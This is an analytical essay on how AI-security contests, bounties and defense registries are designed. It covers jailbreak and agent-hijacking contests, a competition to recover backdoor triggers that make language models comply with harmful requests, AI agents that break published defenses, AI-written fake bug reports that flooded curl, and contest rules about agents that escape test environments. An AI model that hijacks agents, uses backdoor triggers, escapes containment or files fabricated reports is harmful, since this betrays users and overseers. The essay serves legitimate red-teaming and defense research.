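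Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. When the site opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected ones within about a day. The top performer was a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for it. Models have since become more robust, and hijacking an agent may require setting up a web page or forum post for it to read, which takes more technical skill. The site's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson says it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested.

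The new site runs beginners' challenges between major contests, awards training certificates, and can invite its best performers to work on real testing projects. This fits the survey, in which learning ranked almost as high as money. A large prize can attract people who already know how to attack an agent, but it can't give others that skill in the few weeks a contest lasts. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells security testing and needs people to do it.

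### Paying for computers

Some skilled attackers stay away because they can't afford the equipment. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference whose organizers had planted a backdoor in each of five language models. The trigger was a secret phrase that made the model comply with any request, however harmful. Entrants had to recover the phrases or find others that worked just as well, which meant running models with seven billion parameters many times.

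The organizers offered $7,000 in prizes and gave computing grants to all five applicants, most of them undergraduates. Each grant covered about 100 hours on a powerful graphics processor and cost 500 Swiss francs. Two of the three winning teams relied on these grants, and Rando and colleagues say neither could have taken part without them.

The grant to Krystof Mitka made more difference than the grant to the other funded winner, a team called Cod. Mitka came second, far ahead of third place, and recovered one of the five phrases exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Cod finished only slightly ahead of a team that won nothing, so the results would have looked much the same without it.

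The five grants together cost less than half as much as the prizes. The grants also reached people before they did the work, so they could help students who couldn't afford the processor they needed to compete for a prize. Challenges that target commercial chatbots could offer free queries as a similar grant.

Even with the grants, the contest attracted only 12 valid submissions. Rando and colleagues question whether such contests are worth the organizers' time and whether their findings do much to advance research. They are more confident that the contests benefit young researchers. All three winning teams attended the conference, two of them on travel grants.

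### The SDMI challenge

The purpose and terms of a music-industry contest in 2000 put off potential entrants. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record companies and technology firms, planned to control copying with watermarks, which are inaudible signals hidden in a recording. That September it invited the public to try to remove four candidate watermarks and defeat two related technologies. Entrants had about three weeks and could win up to $10,000.

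Don Marti, an editor at *Linux Journal*, called for a boycott. Many programmers disliked the idea of doing cheap security work for a system that would restrict how people could use their music. A larger prize might not have changed their minds, because they didn't want the defense to improve.

A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took part anyway. SDMI gave entrants sample recordings and an automatic online check, but no description of the watermarks or software for detecting them. Felten's team reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. SDMI disputed this because the rules also required a recording to keep its sound quality, which the automatic check couldn't confirm.

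The team would have had to sign a confidentiality agreement to collect any money, so its members gave up the prize and wrote a paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (2001). In April 2001, shortly before they were due to present it, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America warned them by letter that publication could lead to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against getting around copy protection. The contest's terms had permitted attacks on the samples, but the executive argued that publishing the results went beyond that permission.

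The team withdrew the paper and in June went to court for the right to present it. The industry group said it didn't intend to sue, and the researchers presented the paper in August. A judge dismissed their case that November.

SDMI's desire for secrecy was understandable, since the watermarks' makers had trade secrets to protect and a published method of removal would have helped pirates if the industry had adopted the technology. But $10,000 was poor compensation for a team of academics who would have had to give up a paper. Asking the team to delay publication for a few months would probably have served SDMI better. The contest's terms should also have stated that permission to attack the samples included permission to publish the results.

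### Confidentiality, vetting, bans and unpublished data

AI companies have stronger reasons for secrecy than SDMI did, especially when a jailbreak concerns dangerous biology. Academics would more readily accept confidentiality agreements like OpenAI's if the agreements expired once the company had fixed the weakness, or let researchers describe the method in general terms from the start.

Organizers can hardly avoid vetting entrants when a contest involves a model without safeguards, since the model will give dangerous answers to anyone who can use it. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes with such models, and admits only vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. Vetting by qualifications may exclude someone like the Melbourne lawyer. Results in public contests are a better guide to skill than qualifications, and Gray Swan can use them when it invites its top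 performers to work on testing projects, though it still needs to know who they are.

Companies close accounts that repeatedly trigger their safeguards, because they usually can't tell a researcher from a criminal. This can deter a tester who uses the same account for work. An organizer can give entrants separate contest accounts and promise in the rules not to punish attacks made through them. The company could still close a contest account used for anything else.

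Contest organizers also withhold most successful attacks from the public. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave all of the attacks to the US and British government testing centers. Of the 8,648 successful attacks, they published only 95, each of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed commercial models. They had good reason to be careful, because the best attacks carried over well to other models.

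Attackers learn from one another's work. Eighteen of the 24 bug hunters that Akgul and colleagues interviewed mentioned studying published bug reports as a way to learn. If organizers never publish successful attacks, new entrants will find it harder to learn. Dziemian and colleagues partly solved this by releasing their contest's testing environment, so that people can practice with their own attacks. Organizers could also publish old attacks once they no longer work on any model in use.

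### Legal protection for AI testers

Contest entrants normally have the organizer's permission to attack. People who test an AI product without permission may be breaking its terms of service and could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbor, an AI company promises not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to close their accounts. To keep criminals from claiming to be researchers, the company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or offer an independent appeal to anyone it suspends.

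US authorities have only partly reduced the legal risk for researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for biased or dangerous answers counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI testing from the law that Felten's team had faced. The office thought the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own services.

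In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe-harbor statement for AI research that companies can adopt for their own products. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. SDMI's example suggests that a contest should get the same promise from every sponsor and from any outside company whose model or data it uses.

### How do people compare with an automated attacker?

An organizer who can't attract enough skilled people could use AI systems to attack the defense. Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attackers on 29 combinations of task, defense and model from their contest in which entrants could take over a prize by finding a shorter attack. For the automated attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested attacks, received the target's responses and scores for earlier attempts, and revised the more promising ones. It could make up to 800 queries per combination.

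For each of the 29 combinations, at least one person succeeded, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the automated attack, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

The 100% figure favors human attackers because it combines the efforts of up to 500 people, whereas the automated attack ran once on each combination. Nasr and colleagues found that the automated attack's results varied a lot between runs. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, since a combination that resists one run will often resist the next. The attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an organizer would do better to restart it than to let it run longer.

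The human attackers were also at a disadvantage because they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Some put much more effort into certain combinations than into others, and Nasr and colleagues say a fairer test would have given everyone the same number of attempts on each.

In a larger set of automated tests, the attack's success depended heavily on which model the defense protected. Against one of the two defenses that emphasize the user's real request, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47% with GPT-5 Mini. An organizer who tried the automated attack only on GPT-5 Mini could have credited the defense with resistance that came from the model.

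### AI agents against published defenses

The comparison above involved prompts, but breaking an image classifier's defense usually requires reading its code and writing a program to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work.

The researchers collected 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 research papers, and added 24 that Google had rewritten as exercises for students. An agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a set limit. They counted a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on the originals.

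The agent worked in four steps. First, it got the defense to run on an image. Second, it rewrote the defense so that it could calculate how each pixel affected the answer. Third, it used that calculation to change each image once, to check that the direction of the change was useful. Fourth, it repeated the change many times to build a full attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real research code, completed the first step on 31 of the 51 defenses, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11.

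Most failures therefore came before the agent had a working attack to improve. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. A person who knows the old library could still break a defense that survives for this reason.

A later version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), includes stronger models.

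| Attacker | Student exercises broken | Real research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older model on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defenses, so an organizer who tested an automated attacker on tidy examples could easily misjudge how it would do in a contest. These results are from mid-2025, and the rapid improvement between the two Claude models suggests that current models would do considerably better.

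Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts cost only $0.51 per defense on average, or about $26 for all 51 and roughly $4 for each one it broke. But Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that these aren't definitive breaks, because they may have run some defenses with poor settings or in simplified form. A contest would still need someone to check each result against the claims made for the defense.

AI agents have since begun to invent attack methods as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote attack programs and kept the changes that raised their scores. The paper reports that the resulting programs, which need access to a model's weights, outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections. They also worked on models and tasks the agent had not practiced on. The paper argues that any new defense should have to withstand this kind of attack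 before anyone believes claims about it.

FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that two commercial models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be broken for under $300, and that breaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. All the weaknesses FAR.AI found involved known classes of attack for which defenses already exist.

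### What AI-written reports did to curl

Cheap AI tools also let people submit claims without knowing whether they are true. The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, started a bug bounty in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said the share of genuine reports fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. He blamed much of the decline on AI-written reports that described imaginary flaws in convincing detail, and ended the bounty in January 2026.

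When 15% of reports described real flaws, curl's small team had to read about seven to find one, and at 5% it had to read 20. If each report takes an hour to read, the lower rate adds about 13 hours of work per real flaw. GitHub and Google, which have far more staff, restricted their own programs after similar floods of reports.

Stenberg doesn't object to AI tools themselves. In 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used several of them to examine curl's code and sent in a long list of possible problems, which led to dozens of fixes. Rogers knew enough to use the tools well. The people who caused the trouble had put in almost no effort, passing on whatever a chatbot told them and leaving Stenberg's team to check it.

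### Prizes and entry rules for cheap attacks

When attacks cost less, it makes sense to enter with a lower chance of winning. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour and expects to spend 30 hours on a $20,000 prize needs a 15% chance of winning to break even. If an AI agent reduces that to three hours and $200 of computing, the break-even chance falls to 2.5%. The same prize will then attract more people with a small but real chance of success, which may put off specialists if only the first break wins money.

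An organizer should run the available automated attacks before opening the contest. If a few hundred dollars of computing breaks the defense, the organizer has no reason to offer $20,000 for the same result. The defender can fix the weaknesses the tools find, and the prize can then pay for attacks the tools missed. Publishing the list of tools in advance would also save entrants from running them again.

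The rules also need to discourage worthless claims. Organizers can require a program or prompt that reproduces the break, and run it automatically before anyone reads the report. Automatic checking suits most break-it challenges better than software bounties, because the organizer controls the target and has already written a win condition.

When a person has to judge every claim, a refundable deposit may help deter worthless submissions. If an AI-written submission costs $1 to produce and the organizer keeps a $25 deposit when the claim is worthless, the chance of winning must be about 26 times as high for the submission to be worthwhile. The deposit would hardly matter to someone with a 5% chance of winning. It could still deter students and people in poorer countries, so the organizer should waive it for anyone who has already submitted a valid break and return it for any honest attempt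 that fails.

A complete ban on AI tools would be hard to enforce, and it would make the contest a poor test of a defense that criminals can attack with the same tools. Making a person responsible for what an agent does is more practical. Gray Swan's rules require a human participant to direct each AI agent being tested, according to Kahn, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that is misbehaving. It also watches for agents that find an unknown flaw and escape from the test environment.

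Kahn describes this rule as applying to the agents that people attack, but an organizer could apply it to the agents that people use to attack. Each entrant could then run only as many agents as they could supervise, which would limit the number of submissions and make someone responsible for any damage. But the rule would also exclude unsupervised agents run by the thousand, which a criminal might well use. The organizer would have to test the defense against those separately, in an environment that the agents can't leave.

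## Which defenses go untested?

Skilled attackers are scarce and usually choose their own targets, so some defenses never get a serious test. Attackers may skip a defense because it is hard to run, breaking it earns nothing, or an easier target offers the same reward. The rules may also forbid the attack that would work. Other defenses are tested only against a fixed set of attacks that they were built to stop.

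### How many defenses has anyone attacked?

Nobody seems to have counted the published defenses that no outsider has attacked, but there are probably many. Carlini (2020) estimated in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that researchers were submitting 50 to 100 image-classifier defenses to each of the three leading machine learning conferences. He and three colleagues had just spent two months breaking 13. At that pace they would break 78 in a year, while the three conferences would receive 150 to 300, some of them resubmissions.

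In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Since one re-test can cover a dozen defenses, that ratio doesn't prove that most go untested. The number of known breaks is better evidence. While building their test of AI agents, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers and found 211 clearly different defenses with public code. They also reported that later work had shown just over 30 peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Even if all of those were among the 211, about six in seven had no published break. Some of the rest may have withstood an outside attack that nobody wrote up.

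A few people do much of the testing. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini says he has broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones.

Researchers publish many attack papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. But an attack paper can succeed by showing a new weakness in one version of one model under favorable conditions, even if that model has no defense.

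When skilled outsiders test a defense, it usually fails. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three studies that together broke 30 of 32 defenses, or 94%. Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine, and the other two studies broke ten of ten and thirteen of thirteen. Attackers may prefer defenses they expect to break, so the rate among untested defenses could be lower, but an image defense that nobody has attacked doesn't deserve much trust.

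### Why attackers pass a defense by

Old research code often doesn't run. Carlini and colleagues could get the code working for only 46 of the 211 papers that had it. Most of the other code still didn't work after a few hours of effort, typically because it needed outdated software or came without instructions. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong. An attacker could rebuild a defense from its written description, but its inventors could then object that the attacker had broken a different defense.

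Attackers also choose targets that will earn them academic credit. Researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attackers collect many breaks into one paper and choose defenses that readers will recognize. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the paper about the 13 breaks, describes its selection criteria. Each defense had to have been accepted at one of the three leading conferences and to illustrate a clear idea that no other selected defense shared. Source code for all 13 was available from a public site or on request.

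This was a sensible way to spend two months. Skipping near-copies does little harm, because an attack on one will probably work on the others. But a new idea published somewhere obscure would not have made the list.

Leaderboards have entry rules that exclude some defenses. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they resist attack. Its rules, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, allow only defenses that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimization process for each prediction. Defenses that break these rules often obstruct the standard attacks without making the model more robust. That is a good reason to exclude them, but it leaves the defenses most likely to look more robust than they are without a ranking or a standard test.

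### A contest designed to prevent neglect

Brown and colleagues tried to deal with most of these problems in their 2018 proposal for a challenge in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles. They first removed the usual limit on how far attackers may change each pixel. Under a limit that allows each pixel 32 of its 256 possible brightness values, even a ten-pixel image keeps only about one in a billion of its possible versions. Most of the excluded images are noise, but some are rotated pictures or new photographs, which can also fool a classifier and which the proposal allowed.

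Attackers would also have had white-box access, including the training code. To enter, a defense had to pass four tests:

- On a private set of ordinary photographs, it had to answer at least 80% of the time without a mistake. It could abstain on the rest.
- It had to withstand every attack image that anyone had submitted before.
- It had to run in a standard software container and process at least one image a minute on a specified graphics processor.
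- Its code had to be readable and use one of four common programming tools. A review board could reject code that was obfuscated or exceptionally hard to reproduce.

The accuracy test excludes models that are safe only because they never answer. Testing against old attacks screens out copies of broken defenses, although a defender could pass by training on images from those attacks. The container and code rules address the problem that left 165 of the 211 defenses unusable.

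The speed limit allowed 1,500 times as long per image as the Adversarial Vision Challenge did that year, so elaborate defenses could enter. But a 1,000-step attack on the slowest eligible defense would take almost 17 hours per image, which might discourage anyone with only one processor.

The organizers promised to publish every eligible defense by the end of the week after it arrived, but at first there would be no prize for breaking it. Every few weeks, the review board would stake the best defenses, offering a small prize for breaking each one. It would look for defenses that were easy to run and had some chance of surviving, and it would prefer those accepted at peer-reviewed venues. It might make an exception for a prominent defense that was hard to run. Brown and colleagues didn't expect to afford to stake every defense, so one that was both obscure and hard to run would probably have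 gone without a prize.

### Half the money for defenders

The proposal reserved half of the prize pool for defenders and half for breaks. The first defense to go unbroken for 90 days after staking would win the defenders' half, or share it with any others from the same batch that also survived. Each staked defense carried one small prize for breaking it, which teams would split if several broke it in the same week.

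A flat prize for each break discourages attacks on the defenses most likely to win. Brown and colleagues didn't specify the amounts, but suppose the pool is $100,000 and each break pays $1,000. An attacker who values an hour at $100 and is certain to succeed will spend up to ten hours on a defense, which is enough to break weak ones. But a defense that takes 200 hours to break isn't worth attacking for the money, so it could survive for 90 days and collect $50,000 because nobody tried to break it.

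It also creates an opportunity for bribery. An attacker who finds a break on day 80 can earn $1,000 by reporting it, but the report would cost the defender $50,000. The defender could offer the attacker $5,000 to stay silent, and both would be better off. The organizer could reduce this risk by raising the attacker's prize as day 90 approaches, using money from the defenders' half.

### When should a defender stake $1,000?

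A team whose defense the review board did not select could deposit the attacker's prize itself. If nobody broke the defense, the team would get the deposit back, along with its share of the defender prize.

Let *D* be the deposit, *S* the share of the prize that the team expects if its defense survives, and *p* the chance that someone breaks the defense within 90 days. On average, the team gains when

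(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *D*

which is the same as

*p* < *S* / (*S* + *D*)

For a deposit of $1,000, this gives:

| Expected share if the defense survives | Staking pays if the chance of a break is below |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 98% |
| $15,000 | 94% |
| $5,000 | 83% |
| $1,000 | 50% |

A team's expected share must allow for the chance that rivals claim the prize first. If the team sees only a 30% chance that the $50,000 will still be unclaimed after its own 90 days, its expected share is $15,000. At that figure, the team would roughly break even by staking a defense with the same 94% chance of failure as the 32 in the three studies. If the expected share were larger, the team would gain by staking it.

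Those 32 defenses had all faced experts. In a contest, the chance of a break also depends on whether an expert tries. Suppose a team knows that any expert could break its defense, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that one will try. With an expected share of $15,000, betting the $1,000 stake that no expert will try is worth 40% × $15,000 minus 60% × $1,000, or $5,400 on average.

A larger deposit makes that bet less attractive, because the team has more to lose and attackers have more to gain. With a $5,000 deposit, the break-even chance falls from 94% to 75%, and the prize pays for up to 50 hours of an attacker's work instead of 10. Few students could afford such a deposit, but the organizer could lend it to them.

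Self-staking also won't bring in researchers who don't want their defenses tested. Someone whose defense is already published gains little from entering it and could lose $1,000 and a good reputation. The rules could let other people stake published defenses too. A company considering a defense might pay $5,000 to find out whether it works.

### The warm-up and what followed

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, September 2018) announced that the contest would open with a warm-up against fixed attacks. The full contest, with prizes for both sides, would begin once defenders had conclusively beaten those attacks. The organizers wanted to use the warm-up to test their software and make sure the task was possible.

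The warm-up used three attacks. The first tried many combinations of rotations and shifts on each picture to find one that fooled the model. The second made small changes to the pixels and used their effect on the model's probabilities to estimate which changes would help fool it. The third used only the model's final answer and moved along the boundary where that answer changes from bird to bicycle.

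Brown and colleagues expected people to beat these attacks without solving the real problem, and they wrote a defense of a few lines to show that this was possible. It added slight random noise to each image and reported its answer with 100% confidence. The noise kept moving the boundary, so the attack that followed the boundary failed. Rounding the confidence hid the small changes in probability that the pixel attack relied on. Both were well-known ways to make such attacks fail. The rotation attack still worked because it tries every combination and doesn't need the model's output to guide its search.

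A defense's warm-up score also depends heavily on which attacks the organizer picks. The project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists an ordinary network that the organizers entered for comparison. It classified 92.2% of images correctly under the rotation attack but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the other two, so it would have looked robust if the warm-up had used only rotations.

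An outside entry in January 2019 scored at least 95% against all three attacks. On December 14, 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted one that scored 100%. The organizers wrote on the page that they were checking it with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The two-sided phase apparently never opened. The page has no later news, and the code in Brown and colleagues' repository last changed on September 17, 2020.

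The best entry therefore had a perfect score on 2,100 prepared attack images but never faced the unrestricted attackers the organizers had designed the contest for. Its score doesn't show whether it was a good defense, because a few lines of code written by the organizers also beat two of the same attacks.

Tying the main contest's launch to success in the warm-up was probably a mistake. Fifteen months passed before anyone claimed to have met that condition, and by then the organizers may have had other things to do. They could have set a launch date and staked whichever defenses were best at the time. Even if attackers had broken them all in a week, the organizers would have learned whether the staking and judging worked.

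Standard sets of attacks can mislead researchers in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, a widely used set, succeeded against the defense at most 52% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

With image classifiers, a simple check can expose a weak test. An attacker who may change the image without limit can replace a dog with a cat, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this check doesn't carry over directly to language models, where an attack with no limits may still fail without considerable manual work. This makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot's defense is strong or has only met weak attacks.

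### How 65 teams spread their attacks

The 2024 SaTML contest on protecting a chatbot's secret shows that a two-sided contest can get attackers to try many defenses. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, 65 teams attacked the 44 defenses. Teams tried 1,186 of the 2,860 possible team-defense pairings (41%) and succeeded in 610. The average team attacked 18 defenses, and the average defense faced 27 teams. These figures somewhat overstate the coverage, because a single chat counted as an attempt.

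Several of the rules encouraged teams to try many targets. The organizers hosted all the defenses behind one interface, so nobody had to get a stranger's code running, and gave each team $20 of credit for queries. A team's total was the sum of its 42 best scores against individual defenses, so it could leave out two of its own defenses but would lose points if it ignored many others. WhibOx ranked attackers by their single best break, which gave them no such reason to try many designs.

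### Assigning targets and paying for neglected ones

If the attacks are programs, the organizer can run them against the defenses, as the 2017 Google Brain competition did. In the 2018 vision contest that Brendel and colleagues organized, software did this continuously, and the attacks could adapt to each model. A defense didn't have to attract an attacker's interest to be tested. But a program can adapt only in ways its author anticipated, so automated testing doesn't replace having a person study the defense.

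An organizer can assign targets at random. If each of SaTML's 65 teams had been required to examine five defenses before choosing freely, every defense could have had at least seven teams examining it. Some teams would make only a token effort on a target they hadn't chosen. The organizer could pay a modest fee for a written account of what each team tried and keep the main prize for breaks.

Higher rewards for neglected defenses should depend on how much people have tried to break them, not only on whether anyone has succeeded. The SaTML scoring counted only successful attacks, so an unbroken defense that 30 teams had attacked was worth as much as one that nobody had tried to break, although the second needed attention more. An organizer could add $2,000 to the prize for any defense with fewer than 100 hours of recorded attacks, and remove the bonus once the defense reaches 100 hours. This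 would give attackers a reason to start early, whereas a prize that grows with a defense's age rewards them for waiting.

Attackers who work on their own computers could hide their hours to keep the bonus available, and a defender could end it by reporting attempts that never happened. The organizer should count only hours that come with a log or a credible written account.

A minimum number of attack hours matters most for the defender's prize. Suppose a defense takes 500 hours to break on average, and a $1,000 prize attracts only 50 hours of work in 90 days. Under the constant-rate model, the defense has a 90% chance of surviving and winning $50,000. If the rules also require 1,500 hours of attack, that chance falls to 5%.

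At $100 each, those 1,500 hours cost $150,000, more than the whole pool in this example. At the roughly $15 an hour that participants in Anthropic's public demo earned, they would cost $22,500, but few people working at that rate would be specialists. The organizer can't afford to test dozens of defenses this thoroughly.

If an organizer has $50,000 for attackers, it makes more sense to concentrate the money on two or three defenses than to put $1,000 on each of 50. Automated attacks, including AI agents that can read a defense's code, could first eliminate the weak entries at little cost. The organizer could then choose the finalists partly at random, so that an unfamiliar idea from an unknown team has some chance of a serious test.

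## What does a public registry of defenses and breaks add?

A public registry keeps accepting new results after a contest ends, when the contest's own record usually closes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the 2017 and 2018 image contests had deadlines and so could identify the best defenses only at that time. Without a registry, someone who invents a stronger attack two years later has nowhere to submit it, and a company about to adopt one of the winning defenses may never hear of it. A registry can also list the defenses that nobody has attacked, which helps an organizer who can test only two or three.

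### What an entry should contain

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | A number that an attack could disprove, such as "at least 60% accuracy on these 10,000 images" |
| Threat model | What the attacker knows, may change and is trying to do |
| Version | The exact code and weights, or a digital fingerprint of them if they are secret |
| Attacks tried | Every serious attempt, including failures, with the hours, queries and computing it took |
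| Result | What each attack achieved, and who reproduced it |
| Reply | Whether the defenders accept the break, dispute it or have changed the defense |
| Dates | When each claim, attack and reply arrived |

Defensive distillation, the 2015 defense that Carlini and Wagner broke, shows why the first two fields belong together. Its inventors' claim covered attackers who could change up to 112 of an image's 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner needed to change only about 37 on average. A reader who sees both figures together can tell that the attack stayed within the limit and that the claim was wrong.

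The record of effort matters most when no attack has worked. If attackers report 900 hours of failed attempts, then under the constant-rate model a break probably takes them at least 300 hours on average. If the registry accepts only successful attacks, the entry stays blank, just as it would if nobody had tried.

### Four registries

The RobustML website lists image-classifier defenses that have public code, alongside outsiders' analyses of them. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of jailbreak prompts and results for language models. Cryptographers built an earlier registry, *The SHA-3 Zoo*, during a NIST competition to choose a new standard hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint.

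| Registry | Who may add entries | Who checks them | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustML | Anyone with public code | Volunteers, if any come forward | Had fallen behind by 2021 |
| RobustBench | Anyone with a public paper and an eligible model | The organizers, who run a standard set of attacks | Still in wide use in 2026 |
| JailbreakBench | Anyone | An automated grader, with occasional checks by hand | Active until at least mid-2025 |
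| SHA-3 Zoo | Anyone, by email | The cryptographers who ran it | Served a competition that ended in 2012 |

RobustML had a good format. Its companion software, *robustml*, let a defender write the threat model as code and an attacker write a matching attack, and a single command ran the attack against the defense. But the organizers ran no attacks themselves, and Croce and colleagues say outsiders didn't submit evaluations often enough, so the site no longer gave a full picture of the field.

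RobustBench avoids this problem by testing every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Defenders must share their model's weights with the organizers, though not necessarily with the public. The organizers can list a model temporarily without its weights, but they mark the result "unverified" and may remove it later.

Anyone with a stronger attack can report it through a form on the project's GitHub page. The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy under any known attack. AutoAttack also gives a warning when its black-box attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level its white-box attacks reached. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them, so such a gap suggests that the white-box attacks are failing for some technical reason. The warning applied to one model whose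 inventors had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack cut that to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues cut it to 7.4% by running the black-box attack from 30 random starting points instead of one.

The form depends on volunteers, as RobustML did. In 2021, the lowest accuracy for each of the top three models on the leaderboard for small color photographs came from the defenders' own tests. Croce and colleagues also found that researchers tend to try new attacks on the same two well-known defenses. On one of them, the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points. That effort would have been more useful on almost any other entry. Still, the standard test keeps the leaderboard useful when volunteers are scarce, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind.

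JailbreakBench stores the prompts, the model's answers, the grader's decisions and the number of queries. A standard entry has one prompt for each of 100 forbidden requests on each of two models. The grader agreed with the majority of three experts on 90.7% of 300 test cases. To discourage entrants from tuning attacks to the grader, Chao and colleagues forbid them to use it in their methods and may check the results by hand. Chao and colleagues also flag any defense that refuses more than 90% of a matching set of harmless requests.

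A registry that lists several attacks on the same defense can keep people from seriously overestimating it. Chao and colleagues tested four attacks on Llama-2 when it was protected by a filter that blocks text that looks like gibberish. Three attacks succeeded 0%, 0% and 1% of the time, and the fourth succeeded 73% of the time. Testing only the first three would have made the defense look nearly perfect. Nobody had designed the fourth attack to beat the filter, so an adaptive attack might succeed even more often.

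JailbreakBench's original four models, Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and results on them reveal little about a chatbot released in 2026. The Ecosyste.ms record *jailbreakbench* shows code changes until about mid-2025, but the record itself ends soon afterward.

### What the SHA-3 Zoo did differently

An early version of the Zoo lists 48 candidates still in the competition's first round, 20 of them with a known attack. The organizers showed the best attack on each candidate and graded attacks from very theoretical to practical. They let NIST decide whether a candidate was broken.

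That division of labor was sensible, partly because some of the organizers were also competitors. Jean-Philippe Aumasson, whom NIST thanks as an organizer, was the principal submitter of the candidate BLAKE. Dividing the work this way also kept people from dismissing a design too early. The Zoo already listed an attack on JH, a candidate that later became one of the five finalists.

NIST needed the Zoo because it was going to choose a winner and wanted to know about every attack, so designers and attackers both had good reason to keep the list accurate. Late in the competition, ECRYPT II, a European network of cryptographers, was still referring readers to the Zoo for news of the finalists. Nobody is waiting to choose a winner from RobustML or JailbreakBench, but a company or government agency could give a registry a similar purpose by promising to consult it before buying a defense.

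The Keccak Team, whose design won the SHA-3 competition, keeps its own list of outside attacks, *Third-party cryptanalysis*. Keccak scrambles its input in 24 rounds, and attackers practice on versions with fewer. For one two-round version, a listed result cut the work of finding an input that matches a given output from 2⁸⁹ steps to 2²⁸, which an ordinary computer can do. For a three-round version, the work fell only from 2⁴⁷⁵ steps to 2⁴²⁶, which is still infeasible. Readers can see from these results how far attackers are from breaking the full design. A machine learning registry could record near misses in the same way, such as an attack that works only when it changes each pixel by slightly more than the rules allow.

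### Sabre, a defense that kept changing

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense designed to filter an attacker's changes out of an image before classifying it. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper, but Carlini broke the defense before the conference took place.

In a 2024 blog post, Carlini explains why some of the paper's results were impossible. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel's brightness by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier can do better than guessing among ten digits, which gives 10% accuracy. The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack but only 83% without an attack. Diallo and Patras replied that the defense had removed noise from the images. Carlini answered that leaving the images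 unchanged would then have been a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini changed one line to fix a bug in the code that tested the Sabre defense, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

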